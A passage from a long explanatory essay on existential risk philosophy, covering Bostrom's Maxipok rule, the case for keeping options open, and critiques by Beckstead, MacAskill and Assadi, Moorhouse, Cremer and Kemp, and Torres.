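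In reality, resources would grow rather than stay fixed, which makes the early period matter even less. A newly mature civilization would start with so few that even perfect use would add almost nothing to the final total. It might also do best to wait, because some computations take less energy when the universe is colder. A civilization that seemed to be doing very little might be saving its energy for later.

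Inefficiency later on could harm even individuals alive at the start. Minds running on computers could in principle live indefinitely, and the amount of life open to them would depend on the resources they controlled. A small permanent inefficiency would harm them far more than a bad first century. Bostrom accepts the uncomfortable implication that a slightly more efficient long-term future might be well worth a temporary fall in welfare.

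### Keeping options open

A second argument in Bostrom's 2013 paper doesn't depend on counting future lives. We may be badly confused about what is valuable, and we may not yet be able to imagine the best futures. If so, our ability to recognize what is good and steer towards it is well worth preserving and improving. Bostrom hopes for a later humanity with better judgment, better coordination and more powerful technology, whose values have not become corrupted. An existential catastrophe would prevent that humanity from ever choosing which future to pursue.

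He illustrates the danger with a genie that reliably grants humanity one wish for its future. Even if everyone meant well and agreed on the wish, they might not yet know what to want, and could choose a future that looked better than any other but turned out to be dismal.

A small calculation shows how much waiting can be worth. Suppose two rival accounts of what makes a future good are equally likely to be right. Building the right future yields 100 units of value, and building the wrong one yields 1, so committing to either account now has an expected value of 50.5. If waiting loses 1 per cent of the value but gives people a 90 per cent chance of picking the right account, its expected value is about 89. Waiting would then be the better choice unless it carried a risk of extinction above roughly 43 per cent.

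As that last figure suggests, keeping options open is different from standing still. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in midair. A rocket can sit on the launch pad for a long time or drift through space for even longer, but in midair it is burning fuel that will soon run out. If the crew cut fuel consumption until the rocket only just hovered, it could stay where it was for longer, but it would eventually crash. They would do better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. Bostrom likewise thinks humanity should look for a sustainable trajectory rather than try to make its present condition last.

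Bostrom can't mean "keep your options open" as a ban on every irreversible choice, since the rocket in the analogy burns fuel it can't get back. Refusing to act can also be irreversible, as with a permanent ban on changing human nature. Some irreversible events greatly improve our prospects. Greaves discusses the term "existential eucatastrophe", which Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed for an event about as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. Her possible examples include the origin of multicellular life, the industrial revolution and the successful settlement of space. These events would be hard to undo, but each opens up far more possibilities than it closes.

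The argument is better understood as a presumption against any choice that permanently narrows what wiser people could do later, not just against bad ones. People making such a choice may not be able to tell whether it is bad, as with the genie. The presumption is stronger the more a choice rules out and the more we expect to learn. It can also favour an irreversible choice, such as a permanent safeguard against anyone taking sole control of the world, which removes one option to protect many others.

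*Beyond Existential Risk* distinguishes between postponing lock-in and improving it. Governments could postpone it by temporarily banning the acquisition of resources in space, or by writing treaties that lapse unless the parties renew them. They could improve it by spreading power widely and encouraging moral debate before anything becomes permanent. The options argument most directly supports postponement or, where that is impossible or too dangerous, arrangements that later generations can revise.

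The argument for waiting holds only if the people who choose later are likely to choose better than we would, and a society's judgment can get worse. The argument also gives less support than the calculation of lives to ranking a shriek with extinction, because a regime that allows some reform leaves some options open, whereas extinction leaves none. By this argument, a shriek is nearly as bad as extinction only if the survivors have almost no prospect of changing course.

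Bostrom extends the argument in a note, writing that humanity would ideally acquire the means to end its own existence collectively, in case long deliberation showed that this was best. He thinks this unlikely, and he would want humanity to first become wise enough not to use that power by mistake.

### Maxipok

Bostrom turned his view into a rule that he called Maxipok. The 2002 version is to "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is one without an existential disaster. The 2013 version limits the rule to "impersonal" moral action, which means action for the good of humankind as a whole, so it doesn't cover how parents should divide their time between their children and the distant future.

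Maxipok can count against a policy that lowers the risk of extinction, because an OK outcome requires more than survival. Suppose a new system of global surveillance would cut the risk of extinction from 3 per cent to 2 per cent but raise the risk of permanent tyranny from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. Someone who cared only about preventing extinction would support the system. Maxipok counts against it, because the chance of an OK outcome falls from 96 per cent to 95 per cent.

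Bostrom takes this trade-off seriously. He worries that someone may invent an easily made weapon that causes enormous harm and can't be effectively defended against. Preventing its use might require constantly monitoring everyone in the world, which he says would itself risk creating a repressive totalitarian regime.

In both papers he says Maxipok is "at best" a rule of thumb, since there are other moral goals besides preventing existential catastrophe. He offers it as a way to set priorities, because he thinks people waste much of their limited altruism on "feel-good projects". In 2002 he also called it "a kind of satisficing rule", one that aims for a good enough result rather than the best. Maxipok divides outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones and ignores differences within each group, so a superb future counts the same as an adequate one, and extinction counts the same as a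 dystopia that is worse than extinction.

MacAskill and Assadi object in *Against Maxipok* (2026) that smaller permanent losses can matter too. One commenter on the paper's EA Forum version replied that a rule of thumb can't be true or false. On this view, Maxipok should be judged by how often it gives good guidance compared with other rules people might adopt. That is a fair defence of the rule as Bostrom states it, but it doesn't show that Maxipok is the best of those rules.

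Another commenter argued that rivals could agree on Maxipok more easily than on which values to lock in. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world. But it is easier to agree on preventing extinction than on preventing shrieks, because a world order that one government considers ideal may seem dystopian to another.

Maxipok also differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Some risk of extinction always remains. Bostrom's example is a collapse of the vacuum of space that began in a distant galaxy a billion years ago and could reach us at any moment. The worst case therefore includes imminent extinction whatever we do, so under maximin we should choose the action that would be best if extinction were about to happen. Bostrom says this would mean we should all "start partying as if there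 were no tomorrow", which he rejects as implausible. Maxipok avoids this result because it depends on probabilities as well as outcomes. Under Maxipok, a precaution that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 5 per cent is a large improvement, even though the worst case is the same.

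## The view that smaller permanent losses also matter

Under Maxipok, a future that permanently loses 5 per cent of its possible value is just as acceptable as one that loses nothing, because Bostrom counts only "drastic" losses as existential catastrophes. He doesn't say where drastic losses begin. If the line is at 50 per cent of the value that extinction would destroy, the lower of Greaves's two suggestions, then a loss of 51 per cent is an existential catastrophe but a loss of 49 per cent isn't, although it is 96 per cent as bad.

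Some philosophers think any such line is arbitrary. If the future is as large as Bostrom thinks, permanently losing a twentieth of it, or even a thousandth, is an immense loss too.

### Beckstead's changes of trajectory

The philosopher Nick Beckstead made this objection in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), while accepting much of Bostrom's argument. He calls the rough course of the world's development its trajectory, and suggests picturing it as a set of graphs of wealth, technology, happiness and so on over time. Curing a child's blindness benefits the child immediately. It may also speed up development very slightly, moving the world along the same curves a little sooner. A trajectory change, by contrast, alters the curves. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme example, and saving a well-loved species of dolphin would be a much smaller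 one.

Thomas Edison's light bulb mainly sped history up, because somebody else would have invented one later. The United States Constitution changed history's course, because its drafters could easily have written a different document, and it is hard to change now that the country has built its institutions around it. Beckstead is interested in changes of course that last far longer than any constitution has so far.

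Beckstead gives humanity at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving for 100 trillion. Its expected lifespan is then at least 10 billion years, and cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million adds at least 10,000 expected years of civilization. Making the whole future a millionth better is worth just as much, so the argument for reducing existential risk also supports anything else that improves the whole future by the same fraction. Beckstead thinks that lasting shifts in values and social norms could make the future a hundredth, a thousandth or a millionth better or worse. Such a shift would matter less than preventing a catastrophe but might be much easier to bring about.

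He also sees why people might still prefer to work on existential risk, which they can reduce without knowing much about the far future. Small trajectory changes are hard to foresee; nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life, for example. Beckstead therefore suggests indirect measures such as better education, moral upbringing and political systems, but it is hard to tell whether a particular reform would still be doing good in a million years.

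Bostrom replied in 2013 that many changes of trajectory already count as existential catastrophes, a category that includes getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state than necessary. Shrieks are the obvious example. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes his concession that the concept is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously from bad to good. But he thought extinction was sharply different from survival, and he mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best path over time. He also warned that a principle can be made safer by weakening it until it amounts to "do what is best", which is true but gives no guidance.

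### Two kinds of impact

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi turned the objection into a fuller argument in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which they published on 21 January 2026. They compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money at their disposal. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. If a catastrophe has a value of zero, the action changes the expected value of the future by

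(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe more or less likely. The rest is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe. Under maxipok, only the existential impact counts.

In their main example, Strong World Government, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone on Earth. The world's governments can either accept a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century or form a strong world government that eliminates the risk. That government would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilization 5 per cent less valuable at all future times.

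Suppose forming the world government lowers K from 100 to 95 and raises P from 0.99 to 1. The existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = +1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, so forming the government makes the future worse by 4. Under Maxipok, forming it is still the better choice, because the chance of an OK outcome rises from 99 to 100 per cent and a loss of 5 per cent is too small to count as a catastrophe. Maxipok therefore takes account of the risk of permanent tyranny but not of the loss from permanent, mild authoritarianism.

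The result depends on the numbers. Forming the world government would be the right choice if it reduced the future's value by less than 1 per cent, or if it removed a risk of more than 5 per cent. The example also includes the risk for only one century. If the same 1 per cent risk returned every century and nobody found another remedy, humanity's chance of surviving would fall below 95 per cent in the sixth century, and the world government would be the better choice. The example shows that Maxipok can recommend the wrong action, but it isn't evidence of how often that happens.

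MacAskill and Assadi test a more precise form of the rule, under which any action that is near-best overall must also do nearly as well on existential impact, at least in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future. For example, an action that achieves 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact. A commenter on the EA Forum version, *Against Maxipok*, objected that even supporters of Maxipok might never have accepted anything so strong. The commenter also thought that proving better actions exist was not enough reason to give up the rule, and wanted practical guidance on finding them first.

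### Dichotomy

Maxipok would still be a good rule if permanent losses of 5 per cent never happened. MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the assumption that would justify the rule. Under this assumption, possible futures form two clusters, one with little or no value and one with very high value, with hardly any between them, and nothing we do can produce a future outside the two clusters.

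Two further assumptions connect Dichotomy to Maxipok. People must be able to change the probability of ending up in the bad cluster, and the differences in value within each cluster must be very small compared with the gap between them. If Dichotomy and both assumptions hold, nearly all the good anyone can do for the long-term future comes from reducing the probability of ending up in the bad cluster, which contains both extinction and shrieks.

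Dichotomy looks doubtful at first sight. If one person became dictator of a permanently stable world, the result could presumably range from very bad to very good, depending on what the dictator wanted. MacAskill and Assadi still take Dichotomy seriously and examine three arguments for it.

### Convergence on a near-best society

Bostrom's remark about civilizations approaching the best path suggests that those that survive might all reach similar outcomes. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. Similarly, a civilization good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might inevitably go on to achieve 90 per cent. If so, lasting shrieks would be rare, because most civilizations that achieved little at first would later achieve much more.

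The dictator is a problem for this idea too. An immortal ruler with no rivals needn't adapt to competition, so evolutionary pressure wouldn't push the ruler's society towards any particular form. The ruler might learn what is morally valuable and not care. A ruler who expected to be persuaded by moral arguments might even refuse to hear them, to keep their present aims.

A more careful version of the argument starts from how people's spending changes as they get richer. Most people gain less from each extra unit they spend on themselves, but their satisfaction from doing good may keep growing in proportion to what they spend on it. Suppose someone's satisfaction is 1,000 × ln(x) + y, where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral goods. If they have more than 1,000 units, they will spend 1,000 on themselves and the rest on moral goods. They will therefore spend half their wealth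 on moral goods if they have 2,000 units, and 99.9 per cent if they have a million. In a very rich future, people could spend most resources on moral goods even if their wish to do good is weak.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that other wishes can also keep growing with wealth. Some people might want to live as long as possible, or collect galaxies as a hobby. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, they can use any amount of resources competing with each other. Moral spending may also be misguided, as when people build endless temples to a favoured god.

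One commenter on *Against Maxipok* defended a more limited convergence, arguing that people who want to do whatever is morally best would tend to agree on what that is if they pooled their evidence. Pooling evidence wouldn't help if one person simply wanted to help chickens and another wanted to help cows, because more information wouldn't settle their disagreement. The defence is plausible for people with open-ended moral aims, but they would need to control most of the world's resources, and the view they agreed on could still be wrong. If every surviving civilization converged on the same bad outcome, all of them would end in something like a shriek.

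### An upper limit on value

Dichotomy could also be true if a very good future is fairly easy to reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people alive at any one time, all very happy and free to live almost as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. It seems wrong to give up a guarantee of this future for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. Anyone who agrees is committed to thinking that no possible future is more than a thousand times as good as this one.

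An upper limit on value would explain this intuition. On one such view, the value of an outcome is V = f(total wellbeing), where f always increases with wellbeing but never exceeds a fixed ceiling. If the ceiling is low, many kinds of surviving civilizations would get close to it, so the main question is whether humanity survives. But the ceiling can't be so low that the world is already close to it, because then a long future would add little value.

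Counting wellbeing elsewhere in the universe causes more trouble for the view. Suppose f(S) = S / (S + 100), where S is total wellbeing everywhere. In an otherwise empty universe, a civilization with 100 units of wellbeing has a value of 0.5 and one with 200 has 0.67, so doubling wellbeing raises value by only a third. If alien civilizations already contain a million units, doubling our contribution almost exactly doubles the difference we make. The universe may well be large enough to contain many such civilizations, in which case someone who accepts a ceiling on value should act much like someone who doesn't.

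This problem disappears if the ceiling applies only to the difference that humanity makes, but Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, find another problem with that version. If the view totals good and bad things separately and limits each total, a tiny proportion of bad things can ruin a future. Suppose a utopia around one star gets more than halfway to the ceiling, and the view treats good and bad symmetrically. Then one star system's worth of suffering gets more than halfway to the lower limit, and a civilization spread across all the reachable galaxies would lose over half its value because of a single terrible system.

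The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. This makes a very good future easy to reach, but it has a strange consequence. If a million galaxies of good things exactly balanced a million galaxies of bad things, the total value would be zero, and adding one common-sense utopia around one more star would make the whole a mostly great future.

There may also be no limit to how bad the future could be. A world of excruciating suffering seems to become about ten times worse if it has ten times as many victims. MacAskill and Assadi note that roughly 10^22 star systems are reachable. If a utopia around one star is close to the best possible outcome, but suffering around each additional star makes the future equally worse, then even a chance of about one in 10^22 of the worst future could outweigh all the good that survival might bring. On this view, extinction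 would then be better than survival, which is the opposite of what Maxipok requires.

One commenter thought such a future very unlikely, because people whose lives were not worth living could choose to end them. The commenter made an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately as a threat. But this argument assumes that the victims are able to end their lives, and farm animals today aren't. The upper limit is probably the most intuitive of the three defences of Dichotomy, but few versions of it support Dichotomy, and those that do have odd implications.

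### Best uses of resources that are far better than the rest

The remaining defence starts from the opposite idea, that the best futures are very hard to reach. Perhaps the best use of matter and energy produces thousands of times more value than almost any other use a civilization is likely to make of them. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever this best use produces "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever computing material generates the most pleasure per joule. A future full of valorium would be so good that nearly every other future would be worth almost nothing by comparison. This version of Dichotomy would make shrieks extremely common.

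MacAskill and Assadi require the near-best uses to be, on average, a thousand times as valuable as the other positive ones. They count only uses that a future civilization is reasonably likely to choose. An arrangement of matter can be rare among all possible arrangements and still be likely to be chosen. Almost all possible arrangements are worthless, but almost none are cars either, and companies still build cars.

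The evidence comes mostly from human experience and is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described a few seconds of bliss during his epileptic episodes as worth ten years of life. In a preliminary survey, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight rises much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasure does too. These findings may be compatible, because pleasure could level off within each kind of experience while some kinds remain far better than others.

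Another rough test is to choose between two lives. The first is ten years that are continuously as good as the best experiences you have ever had. The second is three days of the best possible experience, followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first life seems to think that the best possible experience is not much more than a thousand times better than the best they know. But they may be failing to imagine how good an experience could be. People didn't evolve to be happy, and other minds might be capable of much greater joy.

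MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. Five months earlier, Moorhouse and MacAskill thought that value per unit of resources was probably distributed very unequally, with a few uses far better than the rest. The two positions are compatible because Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument required only that few uses be even half as good as the best, not that the gap be a factor of a thousand.

### Divided resources

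Even if valorium is thousands of times better than everything else, different groups may control different parts of space. Some might produce valorium while others build temples or collect galaxies. If the groups producing valorium held 30 per cent of the resources, the future would have about 30 per cent of its possible value, and any other percentage is possible. Individuals might also split their own resources between moral and selfish uses. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that giving better moral views slightly more influence before people settle space could make the whole future slightly better, even if it prevented nothing drastic.

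This is the stronger of their two general objections to Dichotomy, because it applies even if the best uses of resources are far better than the others, and even if many but not all societies converge on the best form. An upper limit on value would be a better defence of Dichotomy, since a fraction of the resources might be enough to get close to that limit. But that defence fails if other groups use their share to produce suffering.

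One commenter on *Against Maxipok* argued that dividing resources among enough groups would support Dichotomy. Suppose each territory independently has a 10 per cent chance of being used in the best way. The share used in the best way would typically vary between possible futures by about 9 percentage points with ten territories, but by only about 0.03 points with a million. Nearly every future in which humanity survived would then have almost the same total value, so the main priority would be to ensure that humanity survived until the division.

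The commenter is right about the averages, but the territories might not be independent, because the settlers would all come from one civilization. A change in that civilization's values before they left could raise the 10 per cent to 11 per cent everywhere. It would also be awkward for Maxipok if nearly every surviving future achieved 10 per cent of what is possible, because the "good" cluster might then consist entirely of futures that Bostrom would call drastic failures.

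### Uncertainty about what is valuable

The other general objection is that nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling, or how far the best uses exceed the rest. Suppose someone assigns a 50 per cent chance to all futures being worth either 0 or 100, and a 50 per cent chance to futures being spread evenly between 0 and 100. They should then assign a 40 per cent chance to a future worth between 10 and 90, which is far from a strict dichotomy.

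MacAskill and Assadi notice a gap in this simple argument. The best futures might be much better if Dichotomy is true than if it is false. If they were a thousand times better, all the middling futures in which Dichotomy is false would be worth less than 0.1 per cent of the best future in which it is true. On a common scale, those middling futures would look like failures, and the combined distribution would again have two clusters.

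Whether this happens depends on how we compare amounts of value between moral theories, and philosophers haven't agreed on a method. MacAskill and Assadi find no good reason to expect the effect if Dichotomy rests on convergence or on an upper limit. They find that some methods produce it if the best uses of resources are far better than the rest. But those methods give more weight to a theory on which the best uses are a hundred thousand times better, and still more to one on which they are ten billion times better. Unless our confidence in these theories falls as quickly as the stakes rise, the expected value has no finite limit. MacAskill and Assadi think these methods give such theories too much weight.

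The objection from uncertainty is therefore sound against anyone who is confident in Dichotomy, but it depends on how to compare theories, which is an unsolved problem. The objection from divided resources largely avoids this problem. Even if both objections succeed, they show only that middling futures are possible, and we may still have little influence over which of them we get.

### How narrow the target is

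If nearly every surviving future were close to the best, there would be little room for improvement. The *Better Futures* essays, which Forethought published in August 2025, argue that the room is enormous. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, separates Surviving, the probability of avoiding a future of roughly zero value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve. His own views are close to 80 per cent for Surviving and 10 per cent for Flourishing. He compares what we would gain by completely solving each problem:

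| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from making survival certain | Gain from making surviving futures the best feasible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

With the figures in the first row, raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing every threat to survival. MacAskill adds that a world that narrowly escapes extinction is more likely than others to be badly coordinated and vulnerable. The futures we save by preventing a catastrophe may therefore be worse than the average surviving future.

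Moorhouse and MacAskill give the main argument for a low estimate of Flourishing. They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible future and a "eutopia" if it achieves at least 90 per cent. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They use gambles to compare the value of futures. A eutopia is more than twice as good as another future if an even chance of eutopia or extinction is better than a guarantee of that other future.

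A rich and free society could miss this target without anyone noticing. It might treat conscious digital minds as property. It might instead give them full voting rights and soon lose political control to them, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. People might also fill space with the wrong kind of minds, such as blissful ones that know and achieve nothing when knowledge and achievement matter, or accomplished ones when only bliss matters. Leaving most of space untouched would be ideal on some environmentalist views but would waste nearly everything on other views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think there is often no safe choice that is acceptable on all reasonable moral views.

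They illustrate the danger with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03 and the future at the 99.9th percentile about 0.48. If we treat 0.48 as the best feasible value, only about 1.5 per cent of futures are mostly great, and roughly four in five are worth less than a tenth of the best. If those shortfalls were permanent and we counted any future below a tenth as a shriek, most surviving civilizations in the model would be shrieks.

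The model is only an illustration, and assuming that the factors are independent makes it more pessimistic. A society that reasons well about one moral question may well do better on others. If all five factors always had the same value, the average future would be worth about 0.17, more than five times as much as when they are independent. The critical essay *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls the model a major mistake because it leaves out futures of negative value. The essay also argues that MacAskill understates what follows from his argument. It says that if the value of the future were the product of hundreds of factors, the average future might be so poor that improving it would matter more than survival, even if improvement were extremely difficult.

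Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim that a narrow target alone makes a great future unlikely. They compare humanity to a ship looking for a small island, which it may still find if the crew navigate well. Elsewhere in the series, MacAskill argues that future people are unlikely to aim accurately enough, so his low estimate of Flourishing depends on both the size of the target and the doubts about convergence.

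If he is right, shrieks may be the normal result of survival. Permanently achieving only a tenth of the best feasible future could easily count as a shriek under Bostrom's 2002 definition. But it would not count as a loss under Greaves's expected-value formula if survival usually achieves a tenth of what is possible.

In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Maxipok's recommendation depends on what counts as an OK outcome. A cautious option offers a 5 per cent chance of eutopia, a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. A bold option offers a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. If common-sense utopia is an OK outcome, the cautious option has a 95 per cent chance of an OK outcome and the bold one has 70 per cent, so Maxipok favours the cautious option. But if value grows in proportion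 to resources, a utopia confined to one solar system might achieve only a ten-thousandth of the best feasible value, and it would be a shriek if it could never expand. The cautious option would then have only a 5 per cent chance of an OK outcome, and Maxipok would favour the bold one.

### What remains of Maxipok

The narrow target brings Bostrom and his critics closer together, because if most surviving futures are shrieks, anyone who follows Maxipok already has good reason to care about the values and institutions that MacAskill wants to improve. The best reply to *Beyond Existential Risk* builds on a similar thought. It comes from a commenter on *Against Maxipok*, who proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy in which most of the things that could permanently move us away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than a tenth of the value we would otherwise have had. Most lasting losses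 would then be existential catastrophes, and Maxipok would usually be a good guide. The commenter accepted that there could be exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilization that does good things with it and one that doesn't.

This reply makes Strong World Government look like an unusual case. The reply also fits the product model, in which severe shortfalls are far more common than mild ones. But suppose the best feasible future is worth 100 and the average surviving future is worth 10. Improving a shriek from 1 to 8 would then do as much good as reducing the risk of extinction by 70 percentage points, yet under Maxipok both versions of the shriek are equally bad.

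### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Assadi want people who care about the long-term future to work on a broader group of problems they call grand challenges. These are events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Their examples include the rights of digital beings, the governance of space, and the institutions in place during the transition to artificial general intelligence. Grand challenges also include existential risks of that size.

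A threshold of 0.1 per cent is as arbitrary as the word "drastic", but it matters less because it only helps people choose which problems to examine. They can then compare possible actions by their total effect on expected value. If K is 100 and catastrophe is unlikely, raising K to 100.1 is worth about as much as cutting the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point.

It is harder to know whether anyone can reliably bring about such an improvement. Some of the effects would have to last as long as civilization does, and many people doubt that they would. The commenter who proposed the weaker Dichotomy also complained that MacAskill and Assadi don't directly argue that pursuing grand challenges would do more good than following Maxipok. MacAskill accepts that work on Flourishing is probably less tractable than work on Surviving. He considers this the strongest argument against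 his view, and he claims only that the two are of roughly similar priority. On his illustrative figures, the two kinds of work would be equally valuable if the same effort removed 36 times as large a share of the risk to survival as of the shortfall in surviving futures.

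## The view that unrealized potential is the wrong measure

The dispute over Maxipok is about how much of humanity's potential it is acceptable to lose. Both sides assume that lost potential is the right measure. But as Bostrom wrote in 2002, we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks unless we know what is desirable.

Bostrom later compared "existential risk" to terms such as "democracy". People of any political view can agree that a jar of sterile pebbles is not a democracy, but classifying some countries may require taking a stand on what a democracy ought to be. Similarly, nearly everyone would call a wretched population surrounded by unused technology a failure, but a peaceful society that lives well, stays on Earth and never wants more is much harder to judge. By the total-value calculation, such a society has lost almost all of its potential value, and some critics think this result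 discredits the measure.

### A minority's idea of what is desirable

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) trace the measure to a cluster of beliefs they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism, the view that posthuman ways of living are worth exploring; total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of well-being no matter who has it; and strong longtermism, the view that we should sometimes choose whatever is best for the very distant future. They don't assume that every writer in the field accepts all three. They wrote partly from within the field, since Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran, when they posted the first version in December 2021.

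Few people seem to hold all these beliefs. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that only an act's results make it right or wrong. Total utilitarians are a fraction of that group. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association drew 760 responses, 90 per cent of them from men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Nobody knows how many people outside the transhumanist movement share its views.

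The critics' most telling example is a future in which people live sustainably and as equals for another billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's definition, both this future and a nuclear war that soon kills everybody are existential catastrophes. Two outcomes can belong to the same class without being equally bad, as a defender could point out, but Bostrom calls them comparably serious, and his own figures support the critics. He estimated that there could be 10^32 biological human lives across the reachable universe but only 10^16 on Earth, and on that scale the peaceful billion years is almost indistinguishable from extinction.

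Ord's definition is more neutral, because he treats humanity's potential as the whole set of futures open to it. He wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a low level first and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp argue that people can't postpone this discussion until the threats are gone, because they need some idea of their potential to identify threats to it.

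They also doubt that the neutrality is real. Ord writes at length and with enthusiasm about settling space and treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe, but he doesn't explain why someone who cares most about freedom or equality should agree. Bostrom at least states his transhumanism openly, which makes it easier to argue with. Cremer and Kemp offer one reply on Ord's behalf that they call reasonable, which is that almost nobody would want to live in a nuclear winter and an asteroid strike could remove many good options at once. They expect much less agreement beyond such cases.

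Other critics object that the measure makes terrible events look small. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst wars and epidemics are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, Torres argues that this way of thinking trivializes the Second World War and the Holocaust, and gives longtermists a "moral excuse" to play down comparable atrocities in future. Torres had once defined existential risk much as Bostrom did, as anything that permanently stops us from using most of the cosmos's energy to create what we value.

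*Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes a related complaint about Bostrom's grid, which classes genocide as local. It argues that people who commit genocide are trying to remake humanity permanently by removing some ways of being human, which sounds much like a permanent loss of potential. It also cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who writes that Indigenous peoples have already endured the ecological collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration that other people now dread.

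Bostrom had complained that a database held 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. *Endgame Philosophy* reports that a similar search in March 2020 found 2,103 on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction, but 7,166 on genocide. The chapter argues that scholars of existential risk have paid very little attention to the research on genocide.

Part of the charge is based on a misreading. Bostrom writes that calling a risk endurable "is evidently not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious". A worldwide regime founded on genocide would be existential by his definition if it lasted. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* also points out that Torres quoted Bostrom selectively. Bostrom once described a recoverable disaster as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres left out the next line, where Bostrom suggests that we should perhaps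 have the same attitude toward the collapse of civilization as toward an existential catastrophe, and see both as unimaginably bad.

Beard and Torres (2024) themselves use the phrase about ripples in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* to convey how large today's dangers are, so the phrase may not be the real problem either.

The complaint about priorities still stands. Someone who followed Maxipok strictly would have no reason to prevent a genocide except its effect on the chance of existential catastrophe. *Response to Torres: the case against longtermism* concedes that many of the criticisms of Bostrom are right but argues that Ord's version escapes them. It escapes them only partly. Ord thinks it worth spending something on large catastrophes that humanity would survive, but, as Cremer and Kemp describe his view, this is because they can indirectly make an existential catastrophe more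 likely, so the victims' own losses still play little part in the reasoning.

Bostrom's genie example is a better answer to the complaint about representation. A wish that everyone agreed on would represent humanity perfectly and could still be a terrible mistake, so what people now want can't be the whole measure of a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp accept that being unrepresentative doesn't make a theory false, but they argue that relying on one uncommon theory is dangerous when nobody knows which theory is right. The example also supports their argument, because a small group that is sure the best future consists of digital minds could make the same mistake, with fewer people to notice it.

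Bostrom also supposes that most of the world's people, after reasonable deliberation, would come to favour reducing existential risk. That is easy to believe about extinction, but no one knows whether they would vote to prevent a future in which humanity lives contentedly on Earth for a billion years.

Cremer and Kemp want to separate the scientific study of extinction and global catastrophe from the ethical question of which societies are good. This would prevent some confusion, since journalists keep reporting Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction. But global catastrophes are usually defined by their death toll, often with a threshold of about a tenth of the world's population. A permanent tyranny that took power without bloodshed would then fall outside both scientific fields, although it is one of the outcomes people most fear.

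Greaves is unsure that a purely descriptive definition would help people with different values talk to each other. They would either agree on which events count and disagree about how bad those events are, or the reverse.

### Nobody to miss the missing people

Suppose the peaceful society on Earth lasts a billion years and everyone in it has a good life. It is hard to say who is worse off because that society never settled the stars. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. The people who might have lived elsewhere never exist, so they have lost nothing. Nearly all of the loss Bostrom describes is that such people never live. If that doesn't count as a loss, very little remains apart from what people alive today lose if they die before a better world arrives.

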